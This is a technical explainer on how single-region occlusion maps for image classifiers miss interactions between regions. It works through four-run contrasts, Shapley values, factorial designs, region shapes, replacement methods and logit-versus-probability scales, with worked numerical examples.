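# Finding interacting image features that one-region-at-a-time occlusion misses

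## What occlusion measures and what counts as an interaction

Occlusion is a method for finding which parts of an image a classifier depends on. The classifier is a trained neural network that takes an image and returns a score for each class it has learned, such as "dog" or "tennis ball". An investigator covers one part of a photograph, runs the network again and notes how far the "dog" score falls. A large fall means the score depended on that part. Covering each part in turn gives a map of how much the score depends on each one, without requiring access to the network's internals.

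Covering one part of an image at a time can miss how parts jointly affect the score. Suppose a photograph contains two dogs. Covering either one may leave the score unchanged because the other is still visible, so both look unimportant, even though covering both would lower the score sharply. In another image, the score may depend on two parts being present together. Covering either one then lowers the score sharply, and the map marks both as important without showing that the score depends on the combination. Statisticians call such effects interactions, and finding them requires runs that cover more than one part at once.

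*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods, including occlusion, by three choices: how to remove part of the input, which model behaviour to observe, and how to turn the results into a score for each part. It lists occlusion as replacing parts with zeros, observing the prediction, and removing parts individually. Occlusion can miss interactions because it removes parts individually. The Shapley value, which many of the other methods use, averages a part's effect over many different sets of removed parts.

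### The procedure

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced occlusion to test whether a classifier was locating the object in a picture or using its surroundings. They slid a grey square over the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face covered and a ball still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, lettering on the bodywork produced the strongest response in the network's fifth layer, but the final output was most sensitive to the wheel.

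On a grid of regions the procedure runs as follows.

1. Divide the image into regions. A 7×7 grid of square patches gives 49.
2. Run the model on the untouched image and note the output for the class of interest.
3. Replace one region with grey, blur, noise or generated content, leave the other 48 alone, and run the model again.
4. Subtract the new output from the original one. The difference is that region's single drop.
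5. Restore the region and repeat with the next until none is left.
6. Colour each region by its single drop and lay the colours over the image.

The whole map takes 50 runs. A drop is negative when covering a region raises the output, which means the region counted against the class. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes how the original square moved across the image in fixed steps, from left to right and top to bottom. A grid is the special case in which the step equals the width of the square.

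### Masked outputs and the four-run contrast

Some notation makes the rest shorter. Let N be the set of all regions and S any subset of it. The masked output v(S) is the model's output when only the regions in S are visible and replacements fill the rest. So v(N) is the output on the original image, and v(∅) is the output when nothing of it remains. Writing N∖i for "all regions except i":

single drop of i = v(N) − v(N∖i)

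joint drop of i and j = v(N) − v(N∖{i, j})

An occlusion map measures every drop from the full image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, therefore describe occlusion as an estimate of the Shapley value that uses only one set of visible features. They add that the estimate is unbiased when the features inside the patch are independent of those outside. This is true only if "independent" means that the features do not interact in the model. Statistical independence is not enough. In the paper's running example, the model is x₁·x₂, the input is (1, 1), and occluded features are replaced with zeros. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, but occlusion gives each feature 1, regardless of how the features are distributed in the data.

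The interaction between regions i and j compares four runs, with the other regions held fixed:

interaction = v(both) − v(i only) − v(j only) + v(neither)

Here "i only" means that i is visible and j is hidden. Regrouping the formula's terms gives [v(both) − v(j only)] − [v(i only) − v(neither)]. The first bracket is what region i adds when j is visible, and the second is what it adds when j is hidden. If the two are equal, the interaction is zero and the regions are additive, at least as long as the other regions stay as they are.

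Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, interpret the contrast geometrically. The four runs are the corners of a rectangle, and the model's output is the height above each corner. A plane passes through all four heights exactly when the contrast is zero, and the size of the contrast measures how far the heights depart from a plane. Their example of a surface that bends is a function common in neural networks, which adds two inputs and sets any negative total to zero.

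Measuring the drop from occluding one region takes two masked outputs, and measuring the interaction of a pair takes four. The corresponding contrast for a group of s regions takes 2^s, as Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) note in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*. These counts are for one context, meaning one choice of which other regions are visible.

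### More than the sum, and of what

Take the context in which all other regions are visible, as they are in ordinary occlusion. Then v(both) is v(N), v(i only) is v(N∖j), v(j only) is v(N∖i), and v(neither) is v(N∖{i, j}). Subtracting the two single drops from the joint drop gives

[v(N) − v(N∖{i, j})] − [v(N) − v(N∖i)] − [v(N) − v(N∖j)]

= −v(N) + v(N∖i) + v(N∖j) − v(N∖{i, j})

= −interaction.

The minus sign is easy to lose. Some invented outputs show what it does:

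| | j visible | j hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **i visible** | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| **i hidden** | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Starting from the full image, hiding region i lowers the score by 0.10 and hiding region j lowers it by 0.15, but hiding both lowers it by 0.60, which is 0.35 more than the sum of the separate drops. Starting with both hidden, showing i raises the score by 0.45 and showing j raises it by 0.50, but showing both raises it by only 0.60, which is 0.35 less than the sum of the separate gains. The interaction is 0.90 − 0.75 − 0.80 + 0.30 = −0.35 either way. This negative interaction is called redundancy, and it means the regions can partly stand in for each other. A positive interaction is called synergy, and it means the regions add more together than the sum of what each adds alone. An effect larger than the sum therefore means redundancy when an experimenter removes regions and synergy when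 an experimenter adds them.

*A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) adds features one at a time and identifies two as redundant when only the first one added contributes, whichever that is.

At least one published paper gets the direction wrong. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports switching off features inside a network trained on data from single cells. The joint effect was about 0.74 of the sum of the single effects for pairs, and 0.59 for triplets from the same biological pathway. The paper calls this redundancy and concludes that the model has no logical gates that need several features present at once. But such gates make the joint effect smaller than the sum, so the measurement cannot rule them out. If an output needs both A and B, switching off either removes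 all of it and switching off both removes no more, so the joint effect is half the sum. A floor under the output can also make the joint effect smaller than the sum.

The names also fit only when the regions raise the output. Tsang and colleagues discuss a sentiment classifier reading a text that contains "bad" and "awful", where the pair lowers the score but has a positive interaction. To illustrate with invented scores, if the output is 0 with neither word, −1 with either alone and −1.2 with both, the interaction is +0.8, though the two words are plainly redundant. When regions count against a class, checking the four outputs is safer than relying on the name.

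### What a single drop contains

Any set of masked outputs can be split into a base amount, an amount for each region alone, an amount for each pair beyond what its two regions contribute separately, and so on up to the whole image. Fumagalli and colleagues show that the drop in output from occluding a single region contains that region's own amount plus the full amount of every interaction that includes it. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves the same result for a version of occlusion that averages over random replacement values.

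One of Fumagalli and colleagues' examples is small enough to work through by hand:

F = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Each feature is 1 when visible and 0 when hidden, and the output with all three visible is 5. Hiding x₁ alone lowers the output by 3, to 2. Hiding x₂ alone also lowers it by 3, and hiding x₃ alone lowers it by 2. These drops add up to 8, though the output can fall by only 5. The extra 3 arises because the pair term x₁x₂ is counted in two of the drops and the triple term in all three. The Shapley value avoids this by splitting the pair term equally between its two features and the triple term equally among all three. Negative interactions make single drops smaller, and can cancel a region's own contribution until its drop is near zero.

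In the same example, the interaction between x₁ and x₂ is 5 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 2 when x₃ is visible and 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1 when it is hidden, so the context has to be reported with the value.

When more than two parts are removed, the amount by which the joint drop exceeds the sum of the single drops is a total over many interactions. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) reports such drops for components of a mapping system rather than image regions. The score was the average overlap between predicted and true areas. Removing each of four components separately lowered it by 0.0133, 0.0073, 0.0060 and 0.0018, a sum of 0.0284. Removing all four lowered it by 0.0925. The paper infers that the components overlap in what they do, and the sign of the excess supports that reading. With one run per configuration, the smallest drops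 may well be noise, but the excess of 0.064 is almost five times the largest single drop. The excess does not show which components overlap, because it combines eleven interactions, from six pairs, four triplets and the full set of four.

An interaction index reduces a pair to one number by averaging the pair's interaction over contexts, and different averaging rules can give different results. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) examines a three-way exclusive-or, a function in which changing any one of three inputs flips the output. The Shapley–Taylor index gives every pair zero for this function. The Shapley interaction index spreads the three-way effect over the pairs, so a pair's score no longer separates synergy from redundancy.

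### One factor at a time

Agricultural statisticians faced this problem long before it arose for neural networks. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) argued against the maxim that a field trial should address only one question at a time. A factorial experiment instead varies several factors together, and a full factorial experiment runs every combination of their settings. Two factors with two settings each give four combinations, and the interaction is the same four-run contrast as above.

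The statistician George Box described a trial at the bearing manufacturer SKF that varied three things: the cage, the heat treatment and the curvature of a ring. The cage made little difference. The relative bearing life was 18 with neither of the other two changed, 21 with only the heat treatment changed, 23 with only the curvature changed and 106 with both changed. An engineer trying one change at a time from the standard design would have seen gains of 3 and 5 and probably dropped both ideas. The interaction is 106 − 21 − 23 + 18 = 80.

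Occlusion is also a one-factor-at-a-time experiment, but it starts with every factor present instead of none. Starting from 106, undoing the heat treatment lowers the result by 83 and undoing the curvature lowers it by 85, so both would show up on an occlusion map. Only the joint drop of 88, far below the sum of 168, shows that each factor's effect depends on the other. What a one-at-a-time experiment misses therefore depends on its starting point.

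If effects are additive, changing one factor at a time is adequate. The masked output is then v(∅) plus a fixed amount for each visible region. A region's single drop equals its amount whichever other regions are visible, and the joint drop of any group is the sum of its members' single drops. An occlusion map of 50 runs would therefore predict the output for every mask of a 7×7 grid. But the map alone cannot confirm that the model is additive, because each of its masked runs hides exactly one region.

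The same design question arises with language model prompts, which may include examples, counter-examples and a request to work step by step. *On the variability of generative artificial intelligence methods in conceptual modeling* favours a factorial design over varying one element at a time because the former shows how the elements combine.

Interactions are harder to measure than single effects when outcomes are noisy. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* warns that medical trials need larger samples to detect an interaction than to compare the settings of one factor. A trained network with a fixed grey replacement mostly avoids this problem, because repeated runs give the same output. Random replacements make the output noisy. If each run has independent error with variance σ², a single drop has variance 2σ² and a four-run contrast has variance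 4σ², so the contrast needs twice as many repeats for the same precision.

The larger obstacle is the number of combinations. A full factorial experiment on 49 regions would take 2^49 runs, about 563 trillion, for one image. Statisticians facing too many factors usually run a chosen fraction of the combinations and assume that interactions among three or more factors are negligible. This approach cannot detect an output that depends on three regions at once.

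## Which interactions single-region occlusion misses, and how to notice

A full factorial experiment on 49 regions would take too many runs, but one on two regions takes only four. One table row can therefore show all of a two-region model's outputs alongside its occlusion results. The four models below are invented, and each outputs 0.8 when both regions, A and B, are visible.

| Model | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Single drop of A | Single drop of B | Joint drop | Interaction |
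|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both needed (AND) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Either enough (OR) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Matching (both or neither) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | +1.6 |

Occlusion describes the additive model correctly. Each region adds 0.4 to the output whether or not the other is visible, and the two drops add up to the whole output.

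The photograph with two dogs is an example of the OR model. Hiding either region alone doesn't change the score, so the map is blank, even though hiding both removes the entire 0.8. *Do Explanations Explain?* (Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2022) also plants such pairs of patches in test images, and suggests that a better method would give both patches equal importance.

With the AND model, occluding either region alone causes the largest possible drop, so the map looks just like one for two strong, separate pieces of evidence.

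The matching model is an unlikely object classifier, but a network that judges whether a picture is symmetrical could behave this way, because covering one half with grey breaks the symmetry and covering both halves restores it. The matching model and the AND model have identical maps because they differ only in their output when both regions are covered, which single-region occlusion never tests. If the output is a raw score that can go below zero, an additive model would produce the same map with outputs of −0.8 when neither region is visible, 0 when only one is, and 0.8 when both are. Two drops of 0.8 are therefore compatible with an interaction of +0.8, +1.6 or zero.

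A network can compute OR or AND of two inputs with a single unit that replaces negative values with zero. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) draw a network in which such a unit computes max(0, 1 − a − b), and the output is 1 minus the result. When a and b are both 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output at 1. The output falls only when both are 0, which is OR. They also discuss the minimum of two inputs, which a network can compute as a − max(0, a − b). For inputs of 0 or 1, the minimum is AND.

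### One context per region

As Sarpong and Commey point out, occlusion tests each region in only one of the contexts that the Shapley value averages over, the one in which the rest of the image is visible. With n regions, that context has a weight of 1/n in the average, or about 2% on a 7×7 grid.

Averaging each region's effect over contexts, as the Shapley value does, gives the OR regions nonzero scores but does not reveal the interaction. Each region scores 0.4 in the additive, AND and OR models, so the scores no longer distinguish them. In the matching model, A adds 0.8 when B is visible and subtracts 0.8 when B is hidden, so its Shapley value is zero. *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (2024) describes the same cancellation in a two-player exclusive-or game, where each player flips the outcome in every context but still scores zero.

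Covert and colleagues describe a reverse of occlusion that shows one region on an otherwise empty input and records the gain, v({i}) − v(∅). For the four models in the table, each region's gain would be 0.4, 0, 0.8 and −0.8. This procedure finds the OR regions and misses the AND regions. With two regions, the single drop minus the gain is exactly the interaction. With more regions, the difference is the sum of all interactions that include region i, so a large difference identifies a region worth investigating. On a 7×7 grid, the gains take 50 runs in addition to those for the occlusion map, including one on the empty image. The gains may be hard to interpret because an image with 48 of its 49 patches replaced is unlike anything in the training data, and a gain of zero may only mean that the network recognises nothing in the image.

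*MinShap* (2026) distinguishes how much a feature contributes to a prediction from whether it is redundant once all the other information is available. A drop of zero correctly shows that a region is redundant in this sense, but it doesn't measure the region's contribution or show that the model ignores the region. A region that never changes the output always has a drop of zero, but so can a region that changes the output only when other regions are also occluded.

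People who test climate or economic models have the same problem. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, picture all possible inputs as a cube. Changing one factor at a time from the centre never reaches a corner, and in ten dimensions every point it reaches lies inside a sphere that fills 0.25% of the cube. They consider the practice perfunctory unless the model is known to be linear. In these terms, occlusion starts at one corner of a 49-dimensional cube, with every region visible, and visits only the 49 adjacent corners. Saltelli and colleagues say the habit persists because, when only one factor moves, any change in the output must come from that factor. According to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of methods for valuing flexible investments, most people outside the field think "sensitivity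 analysis" just means changing one factor at a time.

### Redundancy in trained systems

Three papers from 2026 report redundancy outside images, where removing one input at a time is usually called leave-one-out. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) duplicates every agent in a team of language models. Removing any one agent then has no effect, because its clone can do the same work. In another example, a reference attribution gives three roles scores of 3, 11 and 0, while leave-one-out gives them 0, 8 and 0. The paper excludes redundant teams from its main evaluation, on the grounds that they would mostly expose the limits of leave-one-out.

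*ModelLens* (2026) describes a system that recommends a trained model for a given task. A candidate model's name and written description each help considerably alone, but each adds less when the system already has the other. Leave-one-out obscured this overlap, and Shapley scores revealed it.

Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, measured the shortfall on generated time series in which two inputs were equally noisy copies of one signal. They trained a forecaster on the series and compared the pair's leave-one-out credit with its joint drop. When the correlation between the copies was 0.98, the credit was 50% of the joint drop. It was 42% at a correlation of 0.80 and 84% at 0.20, though with a wide spread over the ten repeats. They attribute the shortfall to each copy compensating when the other is left out.

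Much of it has a simpler explanation. Zhao and colleagues measured drops in accuracy, using squared error, not changes in the forecast itself. If a forecaster just adds its two inputs with equal weights, fitted by least squares, its forecast contains no interaction. Yet the single drops in accuracy add up to 1/(1 + ρ) of the joint drop, where ρ is the correlation between the inputs. That gives 51%, 56% and 83% for the three correlations, close to the measured values except at a correlation of 0.80. Correlated data can therefore produce redundancy in a model's error without any in its output. When an investigator measures a class score and uses a fixed replacement, correlations in the data cannot directly produce an OR pattern, so the pattern has to come from the model or from the scale of its output.

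### A check that costs one extra run

The omitted run that distinguishes AND from matching is also the basis of a quick check on any occlusion map.

1. Run the model with every region replaced, which gives v(∅).
2. Subtract this from v(N) to get the drop when everything is hidden.
3. Add up the single drops already on the map and compare the two numbers.

On a 7×7 grid this brings the total from 50 runs to 51. The full drop is 0.8 for the additive, AND and OR models, while the sums are 0.8, 1.6 and 0 respectively. For matching, the sum is 1.6 and the full drop is 0. Shapley values always pass this check because they add up to the full drop by definition. According to Covert and colleagues, occlusion shares every property of the Shapley value they consider except this one, which is called efficiency.

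With two regions, the sum minus the full drop equals the interaction. With more, it is a weighted total, because each single drop contains every interaction that includes its region, a result that *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) also proves for image patches. The full drop counts each interaction only once, which leaves

sum of single drops − full drop = (all pair amounts) + 2 × (all triple amounts) + 3 × (all four-way amounts) + …

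The check also catches redundancy that a search through pairs would miss. If a photograph contains three dogs and any one of them is enough, hiding one or two changes nothing. The single-region drops sum to 0, but the full drop is 0.8. In the opposite case, when an output needs k regions together and depends on nothing else, the single-region drops sum to k times the full drop.

A mismatch proves that the model is not additive over these regions, but the totals can also match when regions interact, because the interactions can cancel. Suppose an image has four regions. A and B are substitutes, so the output rises by 0.4 if either or both are visible. C and D add another 0.4, but only when both are visible. The output is 0.8 with everything visible and 0 with everything hidden. Hiding A, B, C and D one at a time gives drops of 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.4, which add up to the full drop of 0.8 because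 the −0.4 interaction between A and B cancels the +0.4 interaction between C and D. An additive model in which C and D contribute 0.4 each and A and B contribute nothing would produce the same map and the same full drop.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define a more general test called Sensitivity-n. A method passes if, for every set of n features, their scores add up to the drop in the model's output when all n are removed together. Occlusion passes for n = 1 by construction, and the check above is the case where n is the total number of features. They prove that occlusion passes for every n only when the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task.

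They also tested sets of intermediate size. For each of a thousand inputs per dataset, they removed a hundred random sets of features of a given size and correlated the actual drops with the sums of the single-feature drops. For occlusion, the correlation fell steadily as the sets grew, on both handwritten digits and photographs. It stayed near its maximum at almost all sizes for a very shallow classifier of film reviews, where each word seems to have contributed independently of the rest. Comparing the values directly is a stricter test than correlation, which would still be perfect if the single-feature drops predicted exactly twice the actual drop for every set.

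Hiding random groups of regions in a few runs can extend the check in the same way. In the four-region example, hiding A and B together lowers the output by 0.4, where the map predicts 0. Hiding C and D together also lowers it by 0.4, where the map predicts 0.8. Hiding one region from each pair reveals neither interaction, so the check requires several groups.

### Signs on the map

Some maps deserve suspicion before anyone makes an extra run:

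- The prediction is confident but the map is nearly flat.
- The image contains obvious repeats, such as two dogs, and all of them have drops near zero.
- Two or more regions each have a drop close to the whole output.
- The map changes character when the occluding square gets larger.
- The output stays high while an investigator hides the top-ranked regions one after another, then collapses.

A flat map has several possible causes. If the evidence is spread thinly over the image, 49 drops of about 0.016 look flat but add up to about 0.8, which matches the full drop. If the model gives the same class a high score on an empty image, the full drop is near zero too. A probability very close to 1 may barely move under any single mask, even when the underlying score falls. Redundancy is a good guess only when the sum is far below the full drop, and even then the scale of the output could explain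 the gap.

Ancona and colleagues give an example of the last sign in a network that reads handwritten digits. They compared single-pixel occlusion with Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the model's sensitivity to each pixel as the image fades in from a blank. For a handwritten zero, Integrated Gradients marked the empty space in the middle and occlusion did not. Removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest lowered the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the Integrated Gradients ranking lowered it more. Ancona and colleagues suggest that no single pixel in the middle matters much while the others remain, but that deleting several together lowers the score.

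Zhao and colleagues found the same weakness in their forecasters. In 26 of 27 training runs, deleting inputs in order of their Shapley values hurt performance sooner than deleting them in order of the drop each caused when deleted alone. The two orders nearly tied on a dataset with little redundancy. The advantage disappeared when the researchers filled in deleted values using the remaining inputs instead of an average, so whether this sign appears can depend on how deleted values are replaced.

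## Choosing the regions, the replacement and the output scale

Before the first run, an investigator decides where to draw the region borders, what to replace a hidden region with, and which number to read from the model. Each decision can create an interaction or hide one.

### Regions

A bigger square can remove both features of a missed pair, such as the two dogs, only if they are close together. On a 7×7 grid, a 2×2 window can cover 156 of the 1,176 possible pairs of patches (13%), and a 3×3 window can cover 396 (34%). Covering two features in opposite corners requires a window the size of the image. A large window also gives only the joint drop for everything under it, which doesn't show which patches mattered or whether they interacted.

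Early work chose the window size largely by how the map looked. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35, as a compromise between sharp and smooth. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) preferred 10 pixels for the same reason, but noted that maps made with different patch sizes are not simple averages of one another. When a model is additive and the replacement is fixed, the drop in output from occluding a patch is the sum of the drops from occluding each of its pixels, so interactions between neighbouring pixels are one likely reason for the mismatch.

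Small regions have the opposite problem, because they can split one feature into several parts. Suppose a dog's face fills one patch of a 7×7 grid, and covering it lowers the score by 0.8. On a 14×14 grid, the face is split across four patches. If the network needs only one of them, covering any single patch leaves the score unchanged, and the four look redundant. If it needs all four, covering any single patch lowers the score by 0.8, and they look synergistic. Both results are correct for that grid, but they describe interactions between parts of one face, which may not be what the investigator wanted to know.

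Merging the quarters into one region makes the interactions among them part of that region's single drop. The interaction between two merged regions is the sum of all pair, triple and larger interactions that include at least one small patch from each region. Four runs on coarse regions can therefore detect a combination of many small patches, but not locate it. Coarse regions also leave fewer pairs to test than a 14×14 grid, which has 19,110.

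A grid ignores the content of the image and cuts through objects. Superpixels are irregular patches of similar colour that tend to follow visible edges, and SLIC and Quickshift are two common algorithms for drawing them. Neither suits every kind of image. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, compared regions on scanned invoices, budgets and forms. They used LIME, a method that hides random groups of regions and fits the outputs with a sum of one weight per visible region. The R² of that fit is the share of the variation in the output that an additive model accounts for:

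| Regions | R² of the additive fit |
|---|---|
| SLIC superpixels | 0.218 |
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.389 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.508 |
| Boxes around printed text | 0.557 |
| Text boxes, with a 4×4 grid for the rest of the page | 0.328 |
| Text boxes, with a 10×10 grid for the rest of the page | 0.244 |

Every row uses the same classifier, so how additive it looks depends heavily on the regions. The rows also differ in the number of regions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of region shape.

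The choice of regions also affected whether LIME exposed a shortcut. Many of these documents carry an identification code that gives away the class. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region in 15. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues blame superpixels that merged the small code with the background around it.

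Object segments come from a model trained to outline things in photographs. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) uses one called Segment Anything and arranges its segments in a tree, with a car above its doors and windshield. The method scores the large segments first, then splits the highest-scoring ones into parts and scores those. This lets the user choose the level of detail, but low-scoring segments never get split. If the segments were scored by occlusion, two redundant dogs would both score low and stay whole. The method also discards segments smaller than 500 pixels (about 22×22) and gives their space to a neighbour, so a small identification code could lose its own segment.

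Studies disagree on how much the shape of regions matters. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested more than 300 combinations of settings on 1,000 photographs and three networks, using a 7×7 grid and 49 SLIC segments. They removed pixels from the least important to the most important, then in the reverse order, and scored each map by the difference in average output. Segmentation had a significant effect, but the formula that turned outputs into importance scores hardly mattered. All five formulas scored 13.3% with one region hidden at a time, and the four tested with thousands of random masks scored between 24.0% and 25.8%.

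Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, found that the shape of the regions mattered less than the replacement, the number of regions or the model. They measured how quickly the class probability falls as regions are removed at random, whereas Pihlgren and Främling measured the quality of the finished map, so both findings can be right. Neither study measured interactions. For photographs, a plain grid is a reasonable start, and a second grid with a different patch size can show whether an apparent interaction is only between fragments of one object.

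### Replacement

Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways of defining an absent feature. An investigator can insert fixed values, such as grey, draw values from other images regardless of what remains visible, or draw values that are plausible given what remains visible, which is what an inpainting model is designed to do. These methods can give different masked outputs for the same model and regions.

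Blur and noise can leave much of a region's original content in place. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi) points out that a model that tolerates such damage may show little change even if it relies heavily on the region. For example, two blurred dogs may still be recognisable as dogs, so that blurring both lowers the output only slightly and the test misses the redundancy between them.

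Inpainting can make two regions appear redundant when the model uses only one of them. Suppose a classifier uses only region A and outputs 0.8 when A shows part of a dog, while region B shows the rest of the dog. With grey replacements, the output is 0.8 whenever A is visible and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is 0.8 − 0.8 − 0 + 0 = 0. An inpainting model given B may redraw the missing part of the dog in A, which keeps the output at 0.8. If both regions are hidden, it draws background and the output is 0. The interaction is then 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.8, entirely because of the inpainting.

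In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) describe the same situation, in which an object spread over two superpixels disappears only if both are hidden. They consider this a possible advantage, and it is useful for removing the object, but it confounds an interaction test. In one of their photographs, the inpainting model LaMa restored three rose hips from slivers of red left around the mask. Widening the mask by eight pixels removed the rose hips.

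Wider masks can create the appearance of synergy. If a small feature lies on the border between two regions, both masks cover it, so hiding either region removes the feature and hiding both removes no more.

Inpainting is meant to keep masked images closer to what the model saw in training. Lindl and colleagues compared masked and real photographs using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's internal features. The distance was 6.7 for the inpainting model LaMa and 30.5 for filling each superpixel with its mean colour. An older inpainting model did worse than mean colour, at 56.5. An explanation took about 12 seconds with LaMa and 4.4 with mean colour.

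### Hiding several regions at once

An occlusion map hides one of 49 patches at a time, which many networks tolerate. Interaction tests hide more, and the damage to the network's predictions can grow quickly. Balasubramanian and Feizi hid increasing fractions of ImageNet photographs from ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and averaged its accuracy over all the fractions. They tested black fill, grey fill and their own technique, layer masking, which keeps hidden pixels out of the computation at every layer of the network.

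| Regions hidden at random | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16-pixel squares | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.347 | 0.418 | 0.542 |
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.395 | 0.463 | 0.551 |

Scattered black squares look like a maze or a crossword, both of which are ImageNet classes. With black squares, hiding regions at random hurt accuracy more than hiding the most informative ones first (0.181 against 0.340), probably because the informative regions lie together and form a less maze-like pattern. The outline of a mask can also reveal what it hides. For example, a black shape that fits a pair of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. Layer masking reduces both problems but requires access to the network's internals.

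A little algebra shows what such damage does to an interaction. Suppose a model is additive, except that its output also falls by h(k) when k patches are grey, whichever patches they are. For a pair tested with k other patches hidden, the four-run contrast gives

interaction = −[h(k+2) − 2h(k+1) + h(k)]

If every grey patch lowers the score by the same amount, the patches themselves add no interaction. If each one lowers it by more than the last, every pair in the image looks redundant, even two patches of empty sky. For example, if one grey patch lowers the score by 0.01 and two lower it by 0.05 in total, the false interaction is −0.03. If each one lowers it by less than the last, every pair looks synergistic. Testing a few pairs of clearly irrelevant patches gives a rough estimate of this effect.

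In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a network that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but classified the scan as healthy when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour in view. This bias varied with the fraction of the image hidden. They reduce it without changing the network, by passing its raw class scores z through a fitted transformation, Wz + b, that brings predictions on masked images closer to those on the originals.

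If all four runs use the same transformation, the constant b cannot affect an interaction between raw scores, because the four-run contrast adds it twice and subtracts it twice. Sridhar and colleagues get better results by fitting a separate transformation for each fraction hidden. But the four runs of a pair test hide different numbers of patches, so they may use different transformations, whose constants may not cancel. A single transformation is therefore safer for measuring interactions, even if it corrects the bias less well.

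*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 replacements on more than 20,000 explanations. The existing replacements that removed more information also took images further from the training data, and none did well on both counts. Models often gave confident predictions even for an image made entirely of the replacement. This affects the one-run check on an occlusion map, because v(∅) then includes evidence from the replacement itself.

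They also give an example in which inpainting fails completely. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If an investigator hides the snow, the inpainting model paints snow back in, so the most important region appears not to matter. If the investigator hides the dog, the model paints snow there too, which may even raise the score.

Inpainting also becomes less reliable as the hidden area grows. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a text-guided diffusion model to edit images towards the class the classifier ranks second. It limits the hidden area to half the image because, beyond that, the diffusion model often just adds another object.

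Blücher and colleagues measured how much these choices matter together. They combined five replacements, four region counts and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 set-ups, and used each to rank the same explanation methods. Across the set-ups, removing the most important regions first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. Simple replacements such as the mean colour preserved the class probability better than inpainting when regions were large, but inpainting did better when they were small. One version of ResNet-50 had learned to ignore flat patches, and it stayed confident on heavily greyed images where the other did not.

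Diffusion inpainting preserved the class probability best. That result alone could mean either that the images look natural or that the inpainting model redraws the evidence. Blücher and colleagues also found that inpainting closely matched the effect of leaving patches out of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches and can run on only some of them. This match favours inpainting, at least for the random masks they used. When a network can omit patches, doing so avoids both grey squares and invented content.

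For other networks, grey is a sensible first replacement to try in pair tests that leave most of the image visible, because it is repeatable and cannot recreate the hidden content. An interaction is more credible if it also appears with a different kind of replacement.

### Output scale

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. An interaction can exist on one scale but not the other. Suppose a model that decides between "dog" and "not dog" has a logit z of −2 when two regions are hidden, and each region adds 3 when visible. The probability of "dog" is 1/(1 + e^−z).

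| Scale | Neither visible | One visible | Both visible | Each single drop | Joint drop | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.119 | 0.731 | 0.982 | 0.251 | 0.863 | −0.361 |
| Log of probability | −2.127 | −0.313 | −0.018 | 0.295 | 2.109 | −1.519 |

The regions are additive in logits but redundant in probability, because the first region to appear raises the probability most of the way to 1 and the second can then raise it only slightly.

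The sign of the interaction can also depend on the base. If the base is −5 instead of −2, the probabilities with neither, one and both regions visible are 0.007, 0.119 and 0.731, and the interaction is +0.499. Hiding a third region worth 3 logits would lower the base by this amount, so the same pair would look redundant with the third region visible and synergistic with it hidden, although all three are additive in logits.

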